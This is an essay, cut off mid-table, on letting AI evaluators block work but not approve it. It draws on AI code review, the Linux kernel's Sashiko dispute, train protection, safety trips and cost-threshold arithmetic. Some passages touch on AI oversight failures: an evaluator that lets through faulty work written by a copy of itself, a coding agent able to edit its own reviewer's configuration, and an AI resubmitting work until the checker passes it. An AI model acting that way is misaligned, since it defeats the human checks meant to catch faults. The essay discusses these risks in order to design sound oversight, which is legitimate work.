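# Letting AI evaluators reject work but not approve it

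## What it means to reject, to approve and to say nothing

In a reject-only design, an AI inspects a piece of work and may block it, but the work takes effect only if a person accepts it. When AI systems produce more code, reports or decisions than people can read closely, the obvious help is a second AI that reads everything. Whoever installs it must choose how much it may decide without a person.

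Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduces a service in which a team of AI agents inspects proposed changes to a program. In one case, the change was a single line in software that was in live use. It looked routine, and changes of that sort normally get a quick approval, but the AI marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step that establishes who is logging in. The team fixed it before it went live, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Anthropic does not say who or what wrote the line. If a coding assistant wrote it, as is now common, then one AI wrote the change and another inspected it, but a person would still have to accept it, because Anthropic's service does not approve anything.

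The *output* is the piece of work being judged, here the one-line change, though it could also be a report, a claim decision or the reading of a scan. The *AI evaluator* is the AI system that judges the output, and the *human approver* is the person who must accept it before it takes effect. In a *reject-only design*, the evaluator can block an output but only a human can accept one. In a *clear-only design*, the evaluator can accept an output alone, and a human decides everything it does not accept. The evaluator and the human can each make a *wrongful acceptance*, which lets a faulty output through, or a *wrongful rejection*, which blocks a sound one.

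A *flag* is a comment that blocks nothing, a *hold* blocks until a human lifts it, and a *veto* is final. On GitHub, a site where software teams keep and review their code, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. GitHub explains that requesting changes is only informative, and so a flag, unless the project has turned on a protection rule. With the rule on, the change has to wait until the same reviewer approves it or an owner or administrator overrides the block. If the reviewer is an evaluator that may never approve, only a person can lift its block, which makes it a hold.

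### A thousand outputs

The examples from here on use invented numbers. Suppose an AI evaluator checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. The *fault rate*, the share of outputs that are faulty before a given check, is 5% (doctors call this prevalence). The evaluator rejects 40 of the 50 faulty outputs, so its *catch rate*, which doctors call sensitivity, is 80%. It also wrongly rejects 38 of the 950 sound outputs, or 4%. Its *rejection rate*, the share of all outputs that it rejects, rightly or wrongly, is 78 in 1,000, or 7.8%.

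The human approver receives the other 922, and 10 of those are faulty. The fault rate has fallen from 5% to 1.1%, or from one output in 20 to about one in 92. The general rule is short. If f is the fault rate, c the catch rate and w the share of sound outputs wrongly rejected, then the fault rate after the check is

f(1 − c) / ( f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − w) )

which here gives 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.912), or about 0.011. The count stops at the first pass and ignores authors who repair a rejected output and submit it again.

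### Four ways to divide the authority

An evaluator may have the power to reject work, to accept it, to do both or to do neither. These are four different arrangements, even when the evaluator's skill is the same.

| Division of authority | The 922 outputs the AI finds no fault with (10 faulty) | The 78 outputs the AI finds fault with (40 faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| AI comments only | A human decides | A human decides, with the AI's comments in view |
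| AI rejects only | A human decides | The AI blocks them |
| AI clears only | The AI accepts them | A human decides |
| AI does both | The AI accepts them | The AI blocks them |

All four designs exist in code review. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, its service only comments and neither approves nor blocks changes. Anthropic adds that a team can make it reject-only by setting its own merge rules to block changes based on the number of serious findings, while still requiring a code owner's approval. GitHub's Copilot also comments by default. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let its approval count for a whole project or for chosen files, which comes close to a clear-only design (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). CodeRabbit has a single setting that lets its AI both block and approve. Kodus has a separate switch for each power,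 and advises teams to let the AI block in security-sensitive areas and approve small, low-risk changes such as documentation. One organisation can therefore use several of these designs at once, depending on what is at stake.

The comment-only design offers no protection if no person reads the output, and sometimes nobody does. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that an AI was the only reviewer for 148 of 2,675 proposed changes (5.5%) to the instruction files that steer coding agents.

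### What silence means

Under a reject-only design, the evaluator takes no action on 922 of the 1,000 outputs. This does not formally approve them, and they go to a human for a decision. But an output that got past the evaluator is less likely to be faulty than one it never saw, and a sensible approver will notice this after a few weeks. If the approver then starts to accept whatever arrives, they are *rubber-stamping*, which means approving work without an examination that could have led to refusal. All ten remaining faults then take effect, as they would if the AI had the power to approve, even though the rules have not changed.

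The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued publicly over a version of this. In March 2026, *Introduce Sashiko* (Gushchin, 2026) announced an AI system that reviews patches, the proposed changes that developers send to the kernel's mailing lists. Its comments were flags. LWN reported in *The role of LLMs in patch review* that Andrew Morton, who maintains the memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to them. This would have made the flags more like holds, and other maintainers objected.

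By May the system was also replying with a Reviewed-by tag when it found no problem in a patch. A developer who gives that tag states an opinion that the patch is appropriate and has no serious technical issues left. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, objected at once that a tool cannot hold an opinion ("Hammer is not a reviewer"). Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that he trusted Sashiko's feedback significantly more than human reviews, and that it had found real bugs in patches that already carried the tag. Roman Gushchin explained that he had only wanted to tell maintainers when a review had finished without findings, and he paused the tags the same day.

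Roeck's point about quality was serious, and the other maintainers mostly did not contest it, but discussed what an approval is. Gushchin had mentioned that kernel tools had supplied Reported-by tags for years. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that those tags are different because they record a problem that a tool found. Konstantin Ryabitsev argued that anyone who adds their name to a patch takes on a binding responsibility for it. The developer Vlastimil Babka (2026) noted that the kernel's test robots don't get a tag for every patch in which they find no bug, and that a review also covers whether the change makes sense. Nine days after the first complaint, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted Kozlowski's patch, under which only "a person with known identity" can give the approval tag. The kernel thus lets machines report faults but allows only people to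 state that a patch is fit.

Rules about tags do not control what an approver thinks, though. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, use the term "AI Omission Trust" for when a clinician takes the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe, without considering how many cases the system misses. They expect this habit to grow as clinicians come to trust the system. They also expect it to go unrecorded, because the record of a missed diagnosis will show a doctor's oversight and no bad advice from the system. They drew this hypothesis from existing theory and have not tested it.

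Some experimental evidence favours an evaluator that reports only objections. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 volunteers without medical training to look for cancers in 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained one. A computer aid correctly warned of 20 of the 30 and falsely warned on 90 of the 270 normal images. For some volunteers the aid displayed nothing on the remaining images, and for others it displayed a message that a cancer was absent or not likely. Overall, volunteers missed more cancers when the aid gave no warning than when it gave one, and the gap was wider when every image carried a message. The version with the fewest misses gave a definite warning ("Cancer Present") and otherwise displayed nothing. However, the pattern was reversed in one of the four experiments, and no group worked without the aid, so the data cannot separate the harm of a missing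 warning from the help of a correct one.

Current products tend to report more than that. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change looks ready to approve, even where that assessment has no effect under the merge rules. When Anthropic's service finds nothing in a change, it marks the change as having no issues detected.

Silence can also mean that the review was not completed. If Anthropic's service crashes or runs out of time, it posts no findings and blocks nothing, just as it does after a clean review. Only the title of the check reports the error. An approver who overlooks the title will treat an output with a 5% chance of being faulty as though the chance were 1.1%. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), a framework for safety-critical work, proposes that insufficient evidence should lead to rejection, a declared fallback or a decision by an authorised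 person, and never to implicit acceptance. A reject-only design formally satisfies this rule, because a person decides whenever the AI does not object.

An evaluator that can only block or say nothing has no way to express doubt. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on what they would do if part of a change was probably not wrong but they could not verify it in time. For human-written changes, 44.7% would ask for specific evidence, 19.8% would approve and note the uncertainty, and 19.4% would block. For AI-written changes, the answers shifted towards blocking. If the evaluator cannot ask for evidence or note its uncertainty, its silence looks the same whether it is confident or unsure. Letting it flag as well as block solves this, but gives people more comments to read.

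### The argument in five premises

The case for letting an AI evaluator reject and never accept starts from three claims.

1. Wrongful acceptance costs more than wrongful rejection. If the one-line change had gone live, a working service would have lost its login. If the AI had been mistaken, an engineer would have lost some time defending a sound line. In the example the evaluator stops 40 faulty outputs and turns away 38 sound ones along with them, and the more lopsided the two costs are, the easier that price is to pay.

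2. A rejection is easier to check than an approval. An evaluator that rejects can point to a place and name what goes wrong there. Anthropic describes the login fault as easy to read past and obvious once someone has pointed it out. An approval amounts to the claim that there is no fault anywhere, and a person who wants to verify that has to repeat the whole inspection.

3. An unreliable or ill-disposed evaluator does less harm with a veto alone. Ill-disposed here means that the evaluator favours some faulty outputs, perhaps because a copy of the same model wrote them. Whether it misses a fault through weakness or lets it pass on purpose, the output still goes to a person. The one thing it can do on its own authority is stop good work, and the author of that work has every reason to complain.

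These claims are reasons not to let the AI accept work, but they don't establish that the human's acceptance is worth having. As Tan writes, "Human authority does not imply human correctness." So the argument needs two more claims.

4. The human approver has the time and attention to catch what the AI missed. In the example that means finding 10 faulty outputs among 922, and they are the ones that already got past one inspection.

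5. One can tell over time whether the gate still works. A wrongful acceptance may come to light months later or never, so a quiet year proves little. People who run such a gate can watch the rejection rate, and they can plant *seeded faults*, known faults that they place in the stream on purpose to test whether a checker catches them. They have to test the human approver this way as well as the AI, since either of them can stop checking without anyone noticing.

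## The power to stop without the power to start, in engineering and institutions

Engineers and lawmakers separated the power to stop from the power to start long before AI evaluators existed. Chemical plants, railways, car factories and research hospitals all have some party that can block an action but cannot authorise one. Several of these arrangements have been used for decades, and investigators have documented their failures, so they are useful for working out what a reject-only design needs.

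### Machines that can only stop things

A chemical plant has an ordinary control system that keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, which acts only when a reading crosses a limit, by shutting a valve or cutting the power. This second system does not run the plant and cannot restart it. The first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's requirements for these systems, IEC (2003), said that a plant the system had put into a safe state must stay there until someone started a reset, unless the plant's own safety specification provided otherwise. A second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), has since replaced that text.

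HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes an alarm, which alerts an operator, from a trip, which shuts equipment down by itself. Flagging and holding work differ in the same way. HSE does not want trips to reset themselves without adequate justification. Even in a well-designed alarm system, it typically assumes that the operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best. Engineers who need a lower failure rate have to install a trip.

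British trains have two devices that can apply the brakes but cannot drive the train. The Automatic Warning System warns a driver who approaches a signal that requires the train to stop or slow down, and brakes if the driver does not acknowledge the warning in time. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes if the train passes a red signal or approaches it too fast. After either device has braked, the driver must stop and contact the signaller, who controls the signals (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2023). The railway fitted TPWS at around 13,000 signals, some 42% of the total, according to the Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015). At the other signals, a driver can infer nothing from the absence of TPWS braking.

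A train can stand still, but an aircraft in flight cannot. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for such cases, and engineers of self-driving cars use a similar scheme that they call doer/checker. A complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, steers the machine. A simple controller, which performs worse but which engineers can analyse completely, runs beside it. The engineers work out in advance the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still bring the machine back to safety. If x is the list of current measurements (height, speed, angle and so on) and P is a table of weights that they derive from the equations of motion, the set often takes the form

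xᵀPx < 1

A switch computes this number many times a second and hands control to the simple controller when the number comes close to 1. The switching depends only on where the machine is, not on how the complex controller arrived at its command.

### People and institutions that can only stop things

Under US federal regulations in the eCFR, anyone on an offshore oil and gas facility, including a cook, may stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. People told to stop must do so immediately. Work may resume only when the one person who holds "ultimate work authority" on the facility determines that the danger does not exist or no longer exists, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

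The andon cord, a rope above Toyota's assembly lines, is known for letting workers stop production. Toyota UK's *Andon* describes every worker as entitled to stop the line over a threat to quality, and Toyota writes that work does not resume until someone has resolved the problem. The line does not stop at once, however. According to a company booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), pulling the rope lights a lamp, and the line keeps moving to a fixed position while a supervisor hurries over to help. A supervisor who solves the problem within the time allotted to the job prevents the stop. Otherwise the line halts, though Lean Blog (2024) adds that buffers between segments keep the rest of the factory running.

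Medical research in the United States generally needs approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* rule, officials of a hospital or university may turn down a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The Food and Drug Administration has an almost identical rule for the research it regulates, which was still listed on the eCFR's *Review by institution* page in June 2026. Either the board or the officials can stop a study, but neither can start one alone. Economists call this arrangement of successive approvals a hierarchy. The officials cannot override the board's refusal, but the researcher can contest it, because the board must give its reasons in writing and hear a response.

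In the United Nations Security Council, a decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each permanent member can therefore block a resolution alone but cannot pass one alone. By long practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can record its disapproval and still let the resolution through, much as an evaluator might flag a problem without rejecting the work.

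| Arrangement | Who or what can block | What a block triggers | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instrumented system | An automatic system apart from the plant's controls | Shutdown of the plant or part of it | An operator, through a reset |
| Train protection | Equipment on the train and the track | The brakes | The driver, after contacting the signaller |
| Simplex | A switching rule | A simple controller takes over | The rule itself in some versions, a person in others |
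| Offshore stop-work rule | Anyone on the facility | Work stops at once | The person with ultimate work authority |
| Andon cord | Any worker on the line | A supervisor comes, and the line halts if the problem remains | The supervisor, by solving the problem |
| Research ethics rule | The board, or the institution's officials | The study cannot begin | Only the body that refused |
| Security Council veto | Any of five states | The resolution fails | Nobody, though members can propose a new text |

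A train keeps running unless TPWS brakes it, and in Simplex the complex controller flies the aircraft unless the switch acts. Neither system needs a person to accept each movement. A reject-only design does need a person to accept the work, so someone can still catch a fault that the evaluator misses. But most of the arrangements in the table also have features that an AI evaluator does not get automatically.

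### A safe state to fall back on

IEC defines a safe state as the state of the process when safety is achieved, and notes that in some situations this state exists only as long as something keeps controlling the process. HSE similarly distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which fail if the electricity or water they need runs out. On an oil platform, people must obey a stop order immediately, but the person in charge still has to make sure that the work stops in an orderly and safe manner.

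Software has an unusually good safe state because the old version keeps running if an evaluator blocks a change. When the one-line change that would have broken a login did not go live, users kept a working service. This probably explains much of why reject-only designs look so natural in code review.

But sometimes the old version is the hazard, as when a change repairs a security hole that attackers are already using. Blocking that change leaves the hole open. With the invented figures from the example, where the evaluator wrongly rejects 4% of sound outputs, it would block one sound emergency repair in 25. Similarly, blocking a scan reading leaves the patient with a scan that nobody has interpreted, which usually does no harm for an hour but may do a great deal over three months.

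The Security Council is the extreme case. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that it withdraw its forces from Ukraine. The veto preserved the status quo, which was an invasion in its second day. A veto is a safeguard only when it is less dangerous for the Council to fail to act than to act wrongly, which is not always so.

Whoever installs an evaluator should therefore first work out, for each kind of output, what happens if nobody ever accepts it. If little would happen, a hold does little harm. If the situation deteriorates while the output waits, the hold needs a time limit. The andon cord is a better model for this case than the trip, because the line keeps running to a fixed position, which gives someone time to come and look. Someone also has to decide what follows when the time is up. If the output then takes effect anyway, the evaluator has only flagged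 and delayed it. If the output lapses, the evaluator has in practice made a final refusal. Preparing another course of action in advance, such as a second radiologist on call or a temporary workaround for the security hole, avoids both outcomes. This is the "declared fallback" in Tan's framework for safety-critical work.

A reject-only design is impossible for some outputs because there is no time for human approval. If an AI steers a drone, a human cannot approve each command, and rejecting a command does not keep the drone in the air. The nearest substitute is Simplex, which keeps a simple controller ready to take over.

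### Independence from the party under check

If a plant's control system and safety system read the same pressure gauge and it sticks at a low value, the control system lets the pressure rise and the safety system does not react, so one failure both causes the hazard and hides it. The IEC therefore requires the two systems to be separate and independent unless the control system itself meets the safety standard, and it restricts the sharing of devices between them. It also normally requires a manual stop, such as an emergency button, that does not depend on the safety system's computer. Where a plant relies on several protective systems, HSE recommends using different technology, manufacturers or software as needed.

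An AI evaluator may be the same model as the author of the work it checks. Even a different model may read the same mistaken task description, or the author's explanation of why the work is correct. Either can lead it to repeat the author's mistake, as a stuck gauge can mislead everyone who reads it. Whoever sets up the evaluator can reduce this overlap by choosing a different model and withholding the author's explanation until the evaluator has examined the work, but it is harder to know how much overlap remains.

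It also matters who can switch the check off. IEC requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches. Bypasses can be misused. In March 2015, for example, the driver of a steam train near Wootton Bassett told the fireman to open a valve that bypassed an automatic brake demand, and the train then passed a red signal and stopped about 550 metres beyond it (Rail Technology Magazine, 2016). In software, the equivalent of the key is permission to edit the evaluator's instructions or turn off the merge rule. A coding agent has that permission if it can change the file that configures its own reviewer. Human checkers can face pressure from above, which is why the offshore rule forbids reprisals. An evaluator has no job to lose, which is a real advantage over a junior engineer, but a team that finds it annoying can often lower its threshold without asking anyone.

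AI evaluators lack the simplicity that safety engineers look for in a checker. Engineers trust the checker in Simplex because it is simple, and HSE also advises simple solutions over complex ones. For certain programmable devices at the second of its four safety levels, IEC's 2003 text required an assessment showing that the system "does not use artificial intelligence". An AI evaluator is often about as complex as the author whose work it checks, and nobody can analyse it completely.

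The error rates may differ just as much. The Train Protection Strategy Group counted 1,770 occasions between January 2002 and April 2013 on which a train passed a red signal and TPWS should have triggered the brakes. It failed to work properly on five (0.3%), and in two of those cases the cab equipment was already out of use because of a known fault. The evaluator in the example misses 20% of faulty outputs. That failure rate is closer to that of an operator answering an alarm than to that of a trip, so an organisation should not rely on the evaluator as it would on a trip.

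### A cost that people can see

When someone pulls the andon cord, everyone nearby knows. The lamp shows where the problem is, and someone who can help fix it comes over. A worker who pulls the cord without good reason soon hears about it. The disruption of stopping the line therefore draws attention to faults and also corrects a checker who stops it too often.

The cost of stopping can also be so large that people hesitate to stop. On 6 August 2012 a pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, was leaking hot flammable fluid. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015), 40 people entered the unit during the leak, many of them to help decide how to handle it. They included 15 firefighters, three scaffold builders and a pipe clamp contractor. The pipe ruptured that day. The board recommended that California give refinery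 workers authority to stop work they believe is unsafe. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the stop would last until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes.

AI evaluators can have the reverse problem, because their rejections may cause so little disruption that nobody notices them. A person whose work is wrongly rejected will complain, but another AI may simply revise the work and resubmit it, perhaps five times in ten minutes, until the evaluator finds nothing to object to. The human approver then sees only the clean output, not the five rejections. An output that passed on the sixth attempt deserves a closer look than one that passed at once. The remedy is to record every rejection, show the record to the approver, and note whether each rejection turned out to be right, much as a colleague on a production line would ask why it had stopped.

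Diplomats have tried to put a burden of this kind on states that use the Security Council veto. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. The debate can't overturn the veto, but the state that cast it can expect to hear objections in public.

### A reset that is separate from a restart

The railway has good evidence on what people do after a machine stops them. Between its introduction and the end of 2014, TPWS intervened 929 times, without any action by the driver, to stop a train that had passed a red signal. In 41 of those cases (4.4%), the driver reset the equipment and drove on without authority, which the industry calls "reset and continue".

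On 18 August 2006, at Purley, south of London, a freight train passed a red signal by 35 metres and the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) stopped it. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 27/2007* (2007), the driver wrongly believed that a green signal beside the red one applied to his line. He reset the equipment at once without speaking to the signaller and carried on, stopping only at a later red signal. Nobody was hurt. The driver presumably thought he was correcting the machine's mistake.

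A person allowed to lift an evaluator's hold alone can be expected to make the same mistake. The people most likely to override a hold are those who feel sure the output is sound, and some of them are wrong for the same reason the output is. The railway's rule requires a conversation with a second person who has a wider view of the line. An organisation can copy that rule by letting only someone other than the author lift a hold, and only after reading the stated reason.

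The reason for a stop has to be clear enough to act on. RSSB's *Development and evaluation of improvements to the TPWS* (2007), a research project for the British rail industry, tested a prototype control unit in a simulator, and correct diagnoses of why the brakes had come on rose from 65% to 92%. The industry later adopted a clearer three-light display for new trains and let each operator decide whether to convert its old ones. Unnecessary stops are also a problem. The strategy group rejected a stricter setting for trains with weaker brakes, partly because drivers would be stopped more often, might lose faith in the system, and might then reset and continue more often.

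Lifting a block is also separate from starting the work. *Manual reset function*, a clause in a machine-safety standard, requires a reset to be a deliberate action that does not set anything in motion by itself. The operator clears the stop, then starts the machine with a separate action. Merge rules can work the same way, so that dismissing a mistaken finding does not approve the whole change.

When an author repairs a blocked output and the evaluator finds nothing wrong the second time, a reject-only design can safely let the evaluator's hold lift automatically, because a person still has to accept the output. HSE notes that interlocks, which prevent a dangerous action only while the danger lasts, reset themselves in this way by nature. In a clear-only design, the same automatic release would put the output into effect.

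### AI systems with one-way powers

Some recent AI systems contain the same asymmetry, though usually without the human. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, built a classifier that rates how mature an AI project is, from 1 (principles on paper) to 9 (proven in sustained operation). One language model reads a description of the project and proposes a level. Six others each look for gaps in one area, such as the legality of the data, and can cap the level at 6 or 4 if they can quote the passage that reveals the gap. Ordinary program code then takes the lowest of these numbers, and limits the rating to 7 for a project in a regulated field without stated certification. Call the result L. Finally a presiding model reads the whole file and proposes its own level v, and the rating is

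min(v, L)

The presiding model can confirm or lower the rating but cannot raise it. Its instructions include this rule, and the formula enforces it even if the model ignores them. Vasquez and colleagues wanted to keep an impressive result from outweighing a stated deficiency in a single overall judgement. For a thesis on detecting tomatoes, a single model working alone gave a 5 and applied no cap. The model that looked only at data quality found the thesis's statement that the validation data were unbalanced, and the rating fell to 4.

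The researchers ran the system on ten theses from one Mexican institution, with no expert ratings for comparison, so the results cannot show which ratings were right. The panel's ratings averaged 4.5 and the single model's 4.7 on the same scale, and the two differed on two of the ten theses. In both cases, the lower rating came from a gap stated in the thesis. The presiding model confirmed the panel's number in every case the researchers audited. They take this as a sign that it did not mark projects down too readily. The result is equally consistent with a presiding model that contributed nothing, so the one-way power remains untested.

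RAIL also does not meet some of the conditions that the older arrangements do. The six specialists cannot see one another's answers, but all run on the same underlying model. If a specialist returns an unreadable reply, the program treats it as "no cap". Vasquez and colleagues chose this so that a technical fault could never lower a rating, but it means a broken checker lets the work through. A plant engineer would normally want the reverse, such as a valve that closes when the power fails. In a reject-only design, the human approver can still catch what the broken checker missed, provided they know it failed.

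*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026), by contrast, does not let a broken reply count towards approving an action. The system it describes decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action on cloud servers, such as shutting one down. Seven evaluators vote, six of them automated. For protected resources, a single rejection from any evaluator that checks dependencies, or from the one that represents a human reviewer, blocks the action. But the evaluators can also approve actions. Four approvals from three different classes of evaluator can authorise a high-risk action, and none of the four has to come from a person. He and Yu argue that continuous human oversight becomes a bottleneck at scale. They left human approval out of their speed comparison because it takes minutes, far longer than the automated votes.

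## Comparing the costs of the two errors

The argument for a reject-only design depends on the claim that a wrongful acceptance does more harm than a wrongful rejection. That is hard to deny when the faulty output is a broken login. But the evaluator in the running example rejects 38 sound outputs along with 40 faulty ones, so it matters how much more harmful a wrongful acceptance must be for the design to be worthwhile.

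### When an output is too risky to accept

Suppose an output has probability p of being faulty, and someone must accept or reject it. Let C_A be the cost of a wrongful acceptance and C_R the cost of a wrongful rejection. Accepting costs p × C_A on average, because the harm follows only if the output is faulty. Rejecting costs (1 − p) × C_R on average. Rejecting is cheaper when p × C_A exceeds (1 − p) × C_R, which rearranges to

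p > C_R / (C_R + C_A)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes. The threshold is the probability of a fault above which one should reject, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, it is 50%, and one should reject whatever is more likely to be faulty than sound. If a wrongful acceptance costs ten times as much as a wrongful rejection, the threshold falls to about 9%. At a hundred times, it is about 1%, so one should reject even an output that is 98% likely to be sound.

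Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank about $20, since it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one costs about $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. For a $1,000 payment, approving a fraud leaves the bank $1,020 worse off than refusing it, and refusing an honest payment leaves it $40 worse off than approving it. The bank should therefore refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above 40/1,060, or 3.8%. For a $50 payment, the threshold is 23%. An evaluator likewise needs different thresholds for different outputs, and if it uses the same one for a typo fix and a change to the login code, that threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

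In the running example, 1.1% of the outputs that the evaluator doesn't reject are faulty, which is slightly above the threshold for a cost ratio of 1 to 100. Accepting them all on that basis alone would cost more than discarding them all, so some further check has to lower the probability of a fault.

### Two checks in series

When a human checks what the evaluator lets through, a faulty output takes effect only if both of them miss the fault:

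wrongful acceptances per output = fault rate × (1 − AI catch rate) × (1 − human catch rate on what the AI missed)

If the human catches 60% of the faulty outputs the AI missed, the share of all outputs that are faulty and still accepted is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.004, or 4 in every 1,000. About 0.4% of the accepted outputs are then faulty, well below the 1% threshold. If the human catches only 5% of what the AI missed, 9.5 faulty outputs in every 1,000 get through, compared with 10 with no human at all, and the share of accepted outputs that are faulty is still just above 1%.

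The last term is the human's catch rate on the faults that the evaluator misses. Their general catch rate, meaning the share of all faults they would find working alone, can be a badly wrong substitute. Someone who finds 30 of the 50 faults alone has a general catch rate of 60%. If all 30 are among the 40 that the evaluator also finds, this person adds nothing behind it. If the 30 include all ten that the evaluator misses, nothing faulty gets through. Someone who finds only the ten faults that the evaluator misses is more useful behind it than someone who finds the same 40 as it does.

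The last term therefore depends on how much the two checkers' failures overlap. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) measured this for people and four AI models that judged whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic. It used a correlation across 999 images, where 0 means one checker's success on an image is unrelated to another's and 1 means they succeed and fail on the same images. Pairs of models scored between 0.66 and 0.84, while human-model pairs scored between 0.26 and 0.34.

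Even that weak overlap does a lot of damage. Suppose the correlation on faulty outputs were 0.3, with an AI that misses 20% and a human who alone misses 40%. The share of faults that both miss would be

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.139

instead of 0.08. The human would then catch about 31% of the AI's misses, and about seven faulty outputs in 1,000 would get through instead of four. Now replace the human with another AI model that catches 80% of faults alone, and give the two models a correlation of 0.75. The new model would catch only 20% of the evaluator's misses. On these assumptions the human is the weaker checker and still the better second check. The correlations come from judgments about images, though, and may be quite different for code or insurance claims.

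Running the same model a second time adds little protection. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve items such as programs and mathematical solutions whose correct answers were known. When one model voted several times on the same item, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three votes barely helped. Models from different families also shared errors, though less. Requiring every voter to approve gives less protection as this correlation grows. Li and Hai point out that if the models' votes are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, a unanimous approval can even become weaker evidence of quality.

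*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* gives some direct evidence that people find problems AI reviewers miss. In 109 of 139 cases (78%) where a human and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written instruction file, the human raised a concern the AI had missed. The study also gave AI reviewers the same changes, with the full repository, and checked how many of 1,912 expert-confirmed human concerns they also raised. The best reviewer reproduced 3.9% of them under strict scoring. AI comments were often about formatting, while people more often noticed that something was missing. These results are encouraging for the last term of the formula but don't give its value, because nobody knows how many faults the humans and the AI both missed.

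Planting the faults solves that problem. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that none found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People do not seem to share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as errors, a quarter to a third of the time. If that rate carried over, a human would find about two of Litvak's seven, which would be a real contribution but far below 60%.

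### Requiring two consents

Economists studied this arrangement long before AI evaluators existed. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models an organisation as a set of screens that accept or reject projects and sometimes make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if two screens accept it in turn. In a *polyarchy*, it goes ahead if either screen accepts it. If each screen accepts a project with probability q, a hierarchy accepts it with probability q² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − q)².

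If each screen accepts 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, the hierarchy accepts 81% of the good and 9% of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 99% of the good and 51% of the bad. Requiring two consents cuts bad acceptances sharply, but the organisation then rejects almost twice as many good projects as it would with a single screen (19% instead of 10%).

The two systems treat a project differently only when one screen favours it and the other opposes it. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the hierarchy, which requires both screens to approve, is better exactly when projects with these mixed reviews lose money on average. The larger the share of good projects, the more a bad one must lose for this to hold. In the example, 18% of good projects and 42% of bad ones get mixed reviews. If nine projects in ten are good, almost four good projects get mixed reviews for every bad one, so the hierarchy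 is better only if a bad project loses at least about four times what a good one earns.

A reject-only design is a hierarchy, because both the AI and the human must consent, and the AI counts as consenting if it doesn't object. A clear-only design is a polyarchy, because either one can accept the work alone. Sah and Stiglitz note that "accept if both approve" and "accept unless one of them vetoes" lead to the same decisions if coordination costs nothing. But if an AI evaluator crashes, only the approval rule makes the output wait.

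So far the screens have kept the same standards whether or not anyone else was checking. Sah and Stiglitz also let the screens choose their standards, and found that each screen in a hierarchy should be more lenient than each screen in a polyarchy, because another one will check the same project. They therefore warn that a hierarchy may not reject more bad projects than a polyarchy. For example, suppose an approver notices an oddity that is five times as common in faulty outputs as in sound ones. If 5% of unchecked outputs are faulty, an output with this oddity is 21% likely to be faulty. If the evaluator has already checked the output and not rejected it, the probability is about 5%, assuming the oddity made the evaluator neither more nor less likely to object. If a wrongful acceptance costs ten times as much as a wrongful rejection, the approver should reject the unchecked output and accept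 the checked one. A sensible approver would therefore not stay exactly as strict after an organisation adds an evaluator.

### The four designs compared

Suppose a human catches 60% of the faults in whatever they read, whether or not the AI found them, and never rejects a sound output. If the evaluator only comments and the human ignores the comments, the human accepts 20 of the 50 faulty outputs. If the AI decides everything, it accepts 10. Under reject-only review, the human sees only those 10 and accepts 4. Under clear-only review, the AI accepts the same 10 without human review, and the human accepts 16 of the 40 that the AI caught, for a total of 26.

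The table gives the cost in units of one wrongful rejection, for several values of C_A/C_R. The last row is for an organisation that accepts nothing.

| Design | Faulty accepted | Sound rejected | Cost at 1 | Cost at 3 | Cost at 10 | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 2,000 |
| AI does both | 10 | 38 | 48 | 68 | 138 | 1,038 |
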